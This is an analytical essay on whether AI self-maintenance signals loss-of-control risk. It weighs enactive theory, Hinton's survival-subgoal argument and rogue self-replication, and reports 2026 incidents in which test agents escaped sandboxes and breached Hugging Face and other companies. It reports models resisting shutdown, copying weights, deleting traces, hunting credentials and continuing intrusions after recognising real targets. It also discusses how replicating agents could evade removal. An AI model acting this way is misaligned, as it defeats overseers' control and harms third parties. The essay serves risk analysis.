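Di Paolo works in the *enactive approach*, a school of cognitive science that explains thinking by starting from how living things sustain themselves. In Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, Di Paolo said that an AI would need a body and would have to maintain itself in order to care about its survival. By "body" Di Paolo meant an organization in which every part depends on the others and all of them depend on exchanges with the outside, rather than arms and legs.

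The idea goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production. Their basic example is a living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell make its components, including the membrane around it, and the membrane holds those reactions together. The cell therefore produces itself, whereas a car factory produces cars and needs people to repair it.

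Di Paolo (2005) pointed out a tension in this account. A cell must be open to the world to take in the matter and energy it needs to produce itself, but it must also close itself off to remain a distinct thing. It survives by constantly adjusting how much it lets through, according to its own condition and its surroundings. Di Paolo calls this ability to monitor and regulate itself *adaptivity*. Thompson (2011) gives the example of bacteria that swim toward higher concentrations of sugar. Sugar is good for them because they need food to continue existing, and no programmer had to assign it a value. Thompson argues that to have such purposes, a living thing must produce itself and also be able to register whether its situation is getting better or worse.

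The other important term is *precariousness*. A system is precarious if its parts and processes would break down without the activity that sustains them. A cell, unlike a stone, has to stay active to survive. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, analyze precariousness as three kinds of fragility, using the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. A "glider" is a pattern of five lit squares that keeps re-forming as it moves, and one extra lit square in the wrong place can destroy it.

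On this account, a system cares about what it does because nothing guarantees that it will continue to exist. Quanta Magazine applies this test to language models and finds that they fail, because what a model writes doesn't change the model. A chatbot that gives a terrible answer has the same weights afterwards.

Di Paolo can imagine a machine that would pass. Its skills would fade unless it practiced them, but practicing could make it overheat, so it would always have to balance practice against the risk of overheating. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Di Paolo used to ask students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since such a robot might refuse to go to Mars because of the risk.

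An agent that pays for its own server is a harder case than a chatbot because what it does affects whether it keeps running. If it wastes its money, it stops. The *OpenLife* agents were roughly in this position until the researchers started giving them an allowance. But a defender of the enactive view can reply that the agent's weights don't decay while it is idle. Someone could store them for ten years and restart the agent unchanged, which nobody can do with a starved animal. Running out of money stops such an agent but doesn't destroy it, so it is only partly precarious, and other people do all of its physical upkeep.

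### Hinton's subgoal and Mitchell's cup of coffee

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thinks AI systems can come to seek survival without anything like a metabolism. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody tells it to survive, he said, "it will derive this goal."

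In a July 2025 lecture, Hinton illustrated this with a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. Quanta Magazine compared the story with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. The testers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and had given it a company email explaining how it could copy itself. Hinton said his remarks came from a passage in another company's report. Either way, a test like this shows what a model may do when told to put one goal above everything else, which doesn't establish that an ordinary goal would lead a model to try to survive.

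Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejected both the example and the reasoning, which Mitchell called a very old argument based on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. Someone you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. Mitchell also thinks chatbots' fluency misleads us, since no one worries that a video generator will resist being switched off so it can finish a video.

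Hinton and Mitchell are partly talking about different things, which a little arithmetic makes clearer. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of achieving its goal if it keeps running and a smaller chance *q* if someone shuts it down, because another system might finish the job. Resisting shutdown has some cost *c* in the same units, including any weight the agent gives to obeying people. If the resistance is sure to work, it is worthwhile for the goal only when

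*p* − *q* > *c*.

For a cup of coffee, *q* is high because someone else can make it, and *c* is high because a fight over coffee would be absurd. For a years-long project that nobody else would continue, *q* may be close to zero. Hinton is right that an agent can derive survival as a subgoal, but "any sufficiently intelligent agent" is too strong, since an agent might give great weight to accepting shutdown or might not weigh consequences this way at all. Mitchell's example shows that the subgoal is often not worth acting on, but it doesn't show that this is always so.

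Di Paolo makes a different objection to Hinton, that a system that intrinsically cared would put its own existence first and your goals second. Quanta Magazine concludes from this that self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal. This is persuasive as an account of caring, since a person fetching coffee looks both ways before crossing the road because they want to live, not because they want the coffee. But Hinton's prediction is about behavior, and an agent could keep backups and hide from its owners purely as steps toward some other goal, without caring whether it exists.

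### Motive and ability

If Di Paolo is right, today's AI systems have no motive of their own to survive. This concerns their propensity to defend themselves, not their ability to do so. Di Paolo's cautious robot might care a great deal about its existence and still be unable to stop someone from unplugging it.

People can also easily give an AI a motive, as the *OpenLife* researchers and Apollo's testers did. The Quanta Magazine essay finds no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live unless people tell them to. Anyone can give that instruction in a sentence, so the lack of an inner drive protects us only from agents that nobody has told to survive.

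Harm doesn't require a survival motive either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that early versions of Mythos took reckless and unauthorized actions while pursuing goals users had assigned. Mitchell conceded that a system that is only playing a role could still do catastrophic damage if people gave it free rein and control of a bank account.

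The enactive view still gives people who build agents to look after themselves a reason to worry. Di Paolo thinks an artifact as free as an animal is "not inconceivable". If caring comes from having to maintain oneself under precarious conditions, then engineers who gave a machine that kind of organization would give it a motive to maintain itself as well as the ability, and it would put that ahead of the job they built it for.

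## The case for treating self-maintenance as a warning sign

The inability argument covers only AI systems that cannot maintain themselves. Some researchers regard the ability to do so as dangerous in itself, because it makes switching the system off, the remedy for most other AI failures, less effective.

### What an off switch is worth

If a hospital's chatbot starts giving patients the wrong dose of a medicine, the hospital can take it offline that afternoon. Some patients may already have been harmed, but the chatbot won't mislead any more. This works even if nobody understands the fault yet, and engineers can spend the next month finding it. Being able to switch software off also makes it reasonable to release it while it is imperfect, since a mistake does harm only until someone notices.

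An AI system that can defend and repair itself may still be running after its owner has decided to stop it. How much worse that is depends on whether the harm grows. Suppose the system does one unit of harm on its first day, the daily harm grows by a fraction *g* each day, and people have a chance *h* each day of removing the system for good. The expected total is then about

1 / (*h* − *g*)

units, as long as *h* is larger than *g*. With no growth, cutting the daily chance of removal from 5% to 2% raises the expected harm from 20 units to 50. If the harm grows by 1% a day, the same cut raises it from about 25 units to about 100, and the total climbs steeply as *h* gets closer to *g*. People would presumably try harder as the damage mounted, which the formula ignores. But it does show why a modest gain in self-defense could matter a great deal in a system whose harm is growing.

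Attempts to remove malicious software sometimes fail even when it cannot adapt by itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay about agents that copy themselves, gives the example of Emotet. In 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. Emotet had human criminals who could rebuild what the police took, whereas a self-maintaining AI might be able to do this itself.

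### Copies that survive removal

Segerie argued that if a rented processor costs $1 an hour and an agent can reliably earn more than that, the agent can pay for a copy of itself, and the copies can pay for more. Their number would probably level off, leaving something like a virus that never quite dies out. Segerie expected the first such agents to be "very dumb" and thought people could stop them if they caused enough disruption. Segerie also thought that failed attempts to remove the agents would change them.

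The danger begins when a version can hide and resist removal. Attempts to remove the copies eliminate those that are easy to find, so the ones left to multiply are those that hide better or are more inclined to protect themselves, whatever their makers intended. Segerie mentions a simulation of evolution in which organisms played dead to avoid elimination, and expects selection to shift the copies' goals as well as their abilities. Segerie put the chance of this setting off a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60%.

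"Loss of control arrives way before death," Segerie wrote. On this account, it might become impossible to remove all the agents years before they did much damage, so a government that waited for a disaster would act too late.

However, selection works only if the copies differ in ways that they pass on, and exact copies of a weights file don't differ. It also usually takes many generations. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.1 new copies a day and has a 5% daily chance of being permanently shut down, but one copy in a thousand hides better and has only a 3% chance. The ratio of better hiders to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.07/1.05, or about 1.9%, a day, so they take a year to match the rest in number. Even if nobody could ever find them, they would take five months. The population has to survive that long first, so selection makes a failure to remove the copies worse but doesn't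 cause the initial failure.

Some agents vary much more easily. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that rely on a company's model and differ only in about 50 kilobytes of text, which each agent can change by adding a line to its own instructions. The underlying model still limits how capable these agents can become, and the essay compares their likely harm to that of computer viruses. It suggests that people could stamp them out early, but that this might be much harder or even impossible once selection has begun.

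In the discussion under the 2024 post, Segerie granted that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, and said that open-source programmers and businesses would supply most of the improvements. Their work would be faster than evolution, but it is ordinary software development, which would also benefit defenders. An agent that can deliberately revise its own software doesn't have to wait for a useful variation to arise by chance, so the selection argument matters least for the most capable agents.

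The agents that survive may also not be dangerous. People try hardest to remove agents that cause trouble, so the survivors may tend to be agents that earn money honestly and harm nobody. Segerie answers that autonomous AIs would eventually compete with humans for energy and space. That might be true of an enormous population, but it is little reason to think that one that has only just escaped removal would be dangerous.

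*The Agentic Clusterfuck* (2026) disputes the first step, that an agent could earn enough to support itself. Any firm can start a new AI worker for less than a lone agent pays to stay running. If the agent pays $1 an hour and a firm with a bulk discount pays 70 cents, competition will push the price of the work toward 70 cents and the agent will lose money. The essay argues that crime wouldn't solve this, because cartels and intelligence agencies would run cheaper AI criminals. By contrast, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale and thought fraud could pay for it. The *OpenLife* agents were nowhere near supporting themselves, but they weren't trying very hard to make money.

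### Ability, propensity and setting

An AI system that anyone can easily switch off has not caused loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term, however badly it behaves. Bengio and colleagues write in the report that a system that can replicate autonomously or defend itself effectively could be "difficult to contain". By self-defense they seem to mean more than protecting software and computers, since they also mention attacks that would deter people from trying to regain control.

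The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats persistence as one of several abilities that loss of control would require. Others include deceiving people, evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a system would have to combine them over a long period in the real world. In February 2026, the report judged that current systems couldn't do this and that only certain laboratory tests had shown any persistence. It estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By June, METR had seen agents finish far longer projects, so the report's judgment about long-running work is out of date, but that doesn't mean agents can now survive attempts to remove them.

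Ability is only the first of three conditions. The second is a tendency to use that ability against human control. This might come from a person who instructs the system to do so, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or from training that gave the system an unintended goal. The third is the opportunity to do so, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

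There is some evidence of the propensity. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and the researchers say their actions included disabling the shutdown and copying out weights. *All Compute Is Food* (2026), The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, discusses tests in which models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown. But disabling a shutdown command is much easier than surviving when someone cuts the power, so these results are evidence of models' inclinations but don't show what they could withstand.

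The Institute for Security and Technology used a method borrowed from intelligence agencies to list warning indicators for loss of control, including self-preserving behavior and acquiring resources without authorization. The institute found examples of both in Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, including early versions that tried to delete traces of their actions and others that searched for credentials. A test of self-maintenance would complement these indicators, because an inclination to persist is more worrying in a system that can do so.

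Once a widely used model can maintain itself, it is risky to assume that no deployment will meet both of the other conditions, propensity and a permissive setting. A capable system with no inclination to escape and no access to anything important is harmless in this respect. But while every copy of a model has much the same abilities, propensity and setting vary with each user's instructions and permissions. Suppose only one deployment in 100,000 has both the propensity and a permissive setting. Among a million independent deployments, the chance that at least one has both is more than 99.99%. A developer can reduce the risk for all its customers at once by restricting permissions, but it cannot do this for a model whose weights it has published.

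### Ladish's warning and the gap in computing power

In May 2026, Ladish told The Guardian that the world would soon reach a stage at which "no one" could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world (Landymore, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). Palisade had just published an experiment in which models copied themselves to other machines. According to Min (2026), the researchers believed that shutting down one computer would not be enough if working copies existed elsewhere. Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 467* that the worm Guan and colleagues built in a laboratory also had no single point of control that defenders could take offline.

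According to a September 2025 study described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), copying alone doesn't make an AI system dangerous, and its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access matter far more. This is a reason not to treat copying itself as the warning sign, and to pay attention to self-maintenance, since persistence is on the study's list.

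The larger objection, from Ngo, is that rogue copies would have far less computing power than legitimate developers. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte. Uploading that over a slow home connection, at 10 megabits a second, would take more than nine days, and few home computers could run the model. Machines that can run it are expensive, so their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorized use. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, but they would face defenders with better models and many more processors.

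This is a strong reply to the fear that rogue agents would overtake AI companies, but a weaker one to Ladish, who warns that no one could remove them. Emotet's operators surely had fewer resources than the eight countries pursuing them, and Emotet still came back. However, "no one" is a very strong claim. The agents in METR's study of AI companies could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down, and copying a model in an experiment doesn't show that the copies could withstand one.

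### Weapons that are meant to survive

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that armed forces may have reason to build agents that survive without anyone in charge. Most discussions of rogue AI assume instead that its developer would want to be able to switch it off. The agents Dubber and Lazar describe would plan and carry out cyber operations autonomously. The two knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and thought the hardest part to automate was deciding what to do after gaining access.

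Dubber and Lazar compare a rogue robot tank to an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. A cyber agent doesn't depend on supply lines of its own. If it had copied itself across many networks, the remaining copies could replace those that defenders removed, and defenders could never be certain they had removed them all.

A state might build such an agent for deterrence, as a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government or cut it off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think this would appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. The agent would deter attacks only if it could act without orders and survive an enemy's efforts to remove it, so its builders would deliberately give it the ability, the propensity and the access. Dubber and Lazar also expect competition to push states to deploy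 such agents before testing them fully.

But a weapon that its owner cannot recall also endangers its owner. Dubber and Lazar themselves note that nuclear-armed states have publicly indicated that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions. A state could give its agent a secret stop command, but an enemy who discovered the command could use it to disarm the agent. The case for deliberate building depends heavily on how many states would accept that trade-off, which is hard to guess.

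Dubber and Lazar discuss the objection that such agents would be too fragile to work. They answer that the computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. This is good evidence that simple code can be destructive, but not that it can last.

They also consider whether defenders would notice large models moving between computers. They point to past breaches, such as one at the health insurer Anthem, in which intruders transferred hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time. However, a thief can take the data once and leave, while a running agent uses processors and electricity every day. If the daily chance of noticing it at one site is 0.5%, the chance of noticing it there within a year is 84%, and someone is almost certain to notice a large network at one or more of its sites.

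A larger operation can be easier to detect but harder to eliminate, unless its sites share a weakness that defenders can use against all of them at once. Suppose a network has 1,000 sites, any one of which could restart the rest, and defenders have a 99% chance of cleaning each site. Their chance of cleaning all of them is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90% chance, they would need to succeed at 99.99% of sites. The assumption that any site could restart the rest favors the agent, since a machine that holds only part of a large model cannot restart anything alone. Dubber and Lazar concede that running one model across distant machines would be slow, and they expected a workable version to be a few years away.

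Some of their proposals would limit the damage without removing the agent. For example, if a water company can go back to operating its pumps by hand, it can restore the supply while the agent is still running.

### What the two views predict

According to the inability argument, AI systems that cannot maintain themselves will not cause serious harm independently. The argument makes no prediction about systems that can, so it would still hold if self-maintenance made no difference to how dangerous those systems were. The warning-sign view predicts that it does make a difference. Of two systems with the same propensity, access and other abilities, the one that can maintain itself should do more harm on average, and removing that ability should reduce the harm. If self-maintenance were only an indicator of danger, removing it would not reduce the harm.

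The warning-sign view also predicts that attempts to remove rogue agents will begin to fail before the agents do great damage, so investigators should find agents that came back after a cleanup well before a disaster. The inability argument doesn't imply that there will be such a gap.

Segerie's version adds that surviving agents should become harder to remove over time, even if nobody redesigns them. Defenders find the easiest copies first, so the ones they find later would be harder to remove even if no copy had changed. To test this, investigators would therefore have to compare newly made copies with the original agent. If the new copies were no harder to remove after several years, that would count against Segerie's argument about selection, but not against the argument about reversibility, because the agents would still be running.

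## The case that serious harm does not require self-maintenance

The inability argument and the warning-sign view both concern AI systems that outlast attempts to stop them. Another argument is that this is the wrong thing to watch, because an AI system can do serious damage while its owner keeps it running, or before anyone has had time to react. On this view, these harms will come sooner than harm from rogue agents and may be larger. Most of this is compatible with Wijk's argument, which covers only rogue agents operating independently.

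### Damage an agent can do at work

A company that deploys an AI agent gives it the computers, credentials and money that a runaway agent would have to find for itself. The company also pays for the electricity, restarts the agent when it crashes and renews its passwords, so the agent can have broad access to the company's systems even if it is very bad at maintaining itself.

This was the point of Greenblatt's reply to Wijk, although Greenblatt added that the risk didn't seem an especially bad one.

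Small accidents of this kind have already happened. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand companies. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the agent, had told it to change nothing. The data turned out to be recoverable.

The damage such an accident can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do and how soon someone checks on it. Suppose an agent can make one payment a minute, each up to $2,000, without approval, and works unsupervised from six in the evening until eight the next morning. It could lose its owner $1.68 million overnight without any ability to defend or repair itself. A nightly spending cap of $5,000 would limit the loss to that amount.

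Some damage done this way also outlasts the agent. If an agent writes a hidden flaw into the program that monitors other agents, switching the agent off does not remove the flaw. Engineers who don't know about it will keep it running with the rest of the program.

Unlike someone pursuing a runaway agent, an owner can restrict the agent's permissions in advance, read its logs and switch it off. But restrictions can fail, as some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in the summer of 2026.

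### Agents that broke into real companies during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities, with some of the usual safeguards turned off and the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21 and said that all the evidence suggested the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

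According to OpenAI's later technical report, the break-in ran from July 11 to July 13. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or one every twelve seconds. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and contacted the FBI. OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion with its own tests until July 20.

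The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three more incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. Most of the time, the agents believed that the real companies they found were part of the exercise.

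| Agents | What they harmed | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models | Hugging Face: some internal data, credentials and four private code repositories. The agents also got into four accounts on other services. | About two and a half days | Hugging Face detected and stopped it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company: credentials, and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Not published | The agents did not stop on realizing that the company was real. Anthropic found the runs in July. |
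| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran its malicious software. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent stole and used. | The software was online for about an hour | The site hosting the software removed it automatically |
| An internal Anthropic model (one run) | One company's internet-facing application | Not published | The agent stopped after concluding that the target was real |

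Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that on a single day in August, AISI and OpenAI disclosed further escapes, including one in which an agent broke into a real website.

According to Anthropic, none of its agents copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The Mythos 5 agent was poor at some of the things a runaway agent would need to do. It couldn't get a phone number, and every way it tried to raise money for one failed. The *OpenLife* agents had also failed to get past phone verification. But the Mythos 5 agent found a way to do without a number, and its software ended up on 15 strangers' systems, so a low score on a test of self-maintenance would have been falsely reassuring.

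The agents didn't need to last long either. In the simple model from section 2, a system's chance of lasting two and a half days falls to 10% only if it has a 60% chance of going down each day. Defenders would have to watch constantly to remove agents that quickly. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to realize that its models were responsible. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

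Propensity did make a difference in Anthropic's cases. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, where its plan would be wrong, but then talked itself out of the idea. Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but warns that three incidents are too few to be confident.

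The harm was modest compared with what people usually fear from rogue AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with the site's public models. OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident". That fairly describes what the agents could do, but Hugging Face's losses look much like those from an ordinary data breach. However, these agents were after test answers. Agents with the same access and a more harmful aim could have deleted or published what they found.

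So the incidents are good evidence that an agent can break into a well-run technology company within days, but much weaker evidence that it could cause a catastrophe as quickly. It is also debatable whether they count as independent threats. Nobody was directing the agents at Hugging Face, but OpenAI was in effect maintaining them by supplying their processors and electricity the whole time, without knowing what they were doing.

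### People who keep the system running

A criminal who uses an AI agent can handle whatever the agent does badly. If a hosting company asks for a code sent to a phone, the criminal can type it in, and if the company closes the account, the criminal can open one with another company.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in attacks of this kind since September 2026, with organizations in several sectors affected. The agency's own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes how attackers now use agent software built for authorized security testing. They combine it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, which was reportedly used in a breach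 at the European Commission in October.

The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents are faster and cheaper than people, search more thoroughly and don't get tired. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the agency warns that later tools may be stealthier. Such an agent would struggle to stay out of human control for long, but it can still be useful to a criminal, who loses little when a defender blocks it and can try the next target.

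David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, has separately warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't mature enough to rely on. If he is right, AI systems are becoming useful for attacks before they are good at defending anything, including themselves. We would expect this order if the case against watching self-maintenance is correct.

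States use AI agents in the same way. Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said it had disrupted. The group used Claude Code for much of the work, including finding vulnerabilities and collecting credentials. An AI company can cut off such a group's access, but the group survives and can switch to a model whose weights are public. A test of the model would not measure this persistence, because it comes from the people using the model.

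NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the agency's annual review, judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The NCSC had earlier forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The forecast proved wrong about what AI can do in July 2026, when agents drove the Hugging Face intrusion "end to end", in Hugging Face's words. It has been more accurate about how attackers work, since people are still behind the attacks described in the NCSC's post.

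Legitimate owners can also keep a harmful system running because customers pay for it. Suppose a chatbot earns its owner $50,000 a day and does $200,000 of damage a day to other people. If the owner expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, or $20,000 a day, leaving the chatbot on is still profitable. The off switch works, but nobody with access to it wants to use it. Courts and regulators can change this by making the owner pay for more of the damage, but that often takes years.

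One participant in the 2024 forum discussion argued that people would replicate agents for profit before agents replicated autonomously. If an agent can earn enough to pay for its own computer, it can probably earn a little more, and an owner who keeps the difference has a reason to run as many copies as possible. Setting up each server by hand is tedious, so the owner has the agents do some of it. The owner also lets the agents learn from their work in whatever way raises profits, while keeping enough control to shut down copies that malfunction. Like *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, the participant expected competition from such businesses to leave independent agents unable to pay for themselves.

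The participant found this prospect slightly less alarming than autonomous replication in one respect, because managers would still be legally in charge, and an AI would have to pay, persuade or blackmail them before it could gain much power. But the participant found it more alarming in another, because every step would be ordinary business, with no clear point at which to stop.

The predicted order looks right so far. Companies run large numbers of agents for profit, whereas the *OpenLife* agents could not cover their own costs. But the argument is weaker evidence that self-maintenance is unimportant. A business that has its agents rent computers, install new copies and fix faults is paying to develop many of the abilities an agent would need to operate without the business. Replication run by people may come first and also make autonomous replication easier.

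### Two worms with no intelligence

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, were doing damage long before AI agents existed. On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the early internet. It followed a few fixed rules, unlike the AI-driven worms that researchers have since built in laboratories. It is usually estimated to have infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected, although this figure began as a rough guess. Morris apparently intended no damage, but copies of the worm piled up on the infected machines and made many of them too slow to use.

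The Morris worm persisted only by copying itself. Restarting an infected computer removed the worm, but other computers on the network soon reinfected the machine. Programmers at several universities worked out fixes within about a day. Because every copy relied on the same few flaws, the fixes worked against all of them, and the worm was mostly gone within days.

Conficker, a worm for Windows computers, lasted far longer. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. By January 2009, estimates of the number of infected computers ranged from 9 million to 15 million, and the victims included the French navy and Manchester's city council. Companies and researchers then worked together to block the web addresses through which its creators could send it instructions. That greatly reduced what its creators could do with the worm, but Microsoft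 was still finding it on about 1.7 million computers in 2011, and around 400,000 still had it in 2015.

If those last two counts are comparable, the number of infected machines halved about every two years, a net loss of roughly 0.1% a day. That matches the daily risk of the most durable system in section 2's table, which had a 69% chance of lasting a year. The two rates measure slightly different things, since new infections replaced some of the copies that people removed.

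Conficker lasted mainly because of neglect. Many owners never installed the patch, and some infected machines, such as hospital equipment, were hard to update. Owners kept powering and repairing computers they didn't know were infected. A large AI model couldn't rely on this kind of neglect, because it needs expensive machines that are closely watched.

Conficker did have a crude kind of self-defense, however, which people had written in advance. Its creators designed it to interfere with security updates and block the websites of antivirus companies, and they released several new versions in its first five months. Conficker is therefore poor evidence that a program can last without defending itself, though it is better evidence that a program can last without intelligence.

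The two worms also show that a program's lifespan may have little to do with the harm it causes. The Morris worm did nearly all its damage in a couple of days, whereas Conficker lasted much longer but did very little for most of that time.

### What self-maintenance would still add

Someone who thinks self-maintenance matters can accept nearly all of this. The cases show that harm doesn't require self-maintenance, but they don't rule out that it makes harm last longer or spread further.

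How much self-maintenance adds to the harm a system does depends on when the harm happens. For example, a system that does 90 units of harm at once and then 1 unit a day would do 100 units in ten days, and so would a system that does 10 units a day. If better self-maintenance kept each running for 100 days, the first would do 190 units and the second 1,000. Self-maintenance therefore matters much less for a system that steals a database than for one that commits fraud every day.

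The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence that self-maintenance matters in practice. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal services. It took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and by the end of July 6 it had blocked the routes they had used. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had found another way onto the internet by July 8, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. If the first clean-up had kept agents off the internet, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have happened, at least not that week.

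OpenAI itself had helped the agents by restarting the tests on July 7. They could get back in after a clean-up only because the company kept giving them computers to run on. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it ended this fairly quickly. By July 23 it had shut down everything it knew to be running on that family of models, and on July 29 it found and stopped one last, little-used version. Agents that were as good at breaking in but could also survive that shutdown could have gone on to other companies.

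## Does skill at patching software come with skill at attacking it?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of attacking skill. Researchers also test how well models patch vulnerabilities, and they have published more results on patching than on any other self-defense ability. A high patching score is much of a warning about what a model could do to other people's computers only if skill at patching comes with skill at attacking. If it does, the warning applies even to a model that never protects its own computers.

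### What finding, exploiting and patching share

Attackers and patchers both start by reading the code, looking for an unsafe assumption, and working out which inputs trigger the flaw. The attacker then has to turn the flaw into an exploit that achieves something, often despite other defenses. The patcher has to find the underlying mistake, which may be far from where the program crashes, then fix it and test the fix. A careful patcher also writes a small exploit to confirm that the flaw is real and that the patch works.

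A patching test is therefore better evidence about attack skill if the model has to find the flaw first. When testers point out the flaw, the test mainly measures skill at fixing it, which attackers don't need.

An exploit is also much easier to judge than a patch. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an exploit works, that alone shows it succeeded, while a patch has to remove the flaw and break nothing else. Its example is a file server with a flaw that lets outsiders read private files. The same mistake may occur in several parts of the program. An attacker needs only one instance, but a defender has to fix them all, and can't simply turn off downloads, because the server exists to provide them.

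Suppose a program has ten flaws and a defender has an 80% chance of finding and fixing each one. The defender then has about an 11% chance of fixing all ten. An attacker who independently has only a 20% chance of finding each flaw has a 34% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. This chance would be lower if both used the same model, since the attacker would tend to find flaws that the defender had already fixed. Still, a poor attacker can sometimes beat a good defender. A system that could reliably secure its own software against unknown flaws would have to be very good at finding them, and would probably be good at finding them in other people's software too.

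### A winner that stopped playing

In August 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, the first hacking tournament between machines. Seven teams entered cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In each of 96 rounds, the machines had to keep a set of services running, patch the flaws in them and attack their rivals' copies. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes how DARPA also gave each machine's patches to its rivals, which could copy them or look for ways around them. Brumley co-founded the company that built the winning machine, Mayhem.

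A security researcher, fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, pieced together the scoring from DARPA's documents. For each service in each round,

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the service was slow or broken. Security was 2 if no rival had a working exploit for the service, and could fall to 1 if a rival did. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of rivals the machine could exploit. A perfect machine would score 400. A machine that did nothing would score 200 if no rival had an exploit and 100 if a rival did.

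Because the formula multiplies the three parts, a patch could lower the score. Suppose a patch makes a service safe but cuts its availability to 0.9. Ignoring any bonus for attacks, the patched service earns 180. The unpatched one earns 100 if a rival has an exploit and 200 otherwise, so the patch is worth installing only if the chance of an exploit is above 20%. Brumley says Mayhem could do better by leaving a bug in place if the patch slowed the program by more than 5%. Computerworld reports that a rival machine, Rubeus, installed a patch that used so much processing power that its other services suffered.

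Mayhem came first (DARPA, 2016), even though it reportedly crashed more than halfway through the contest (Zurier, 2016). Computerworld says it was down for most of the last 30 rounds, and TechBeacon says it recovered near the end. According to fuzyll, it failed because it took too long to receive data.

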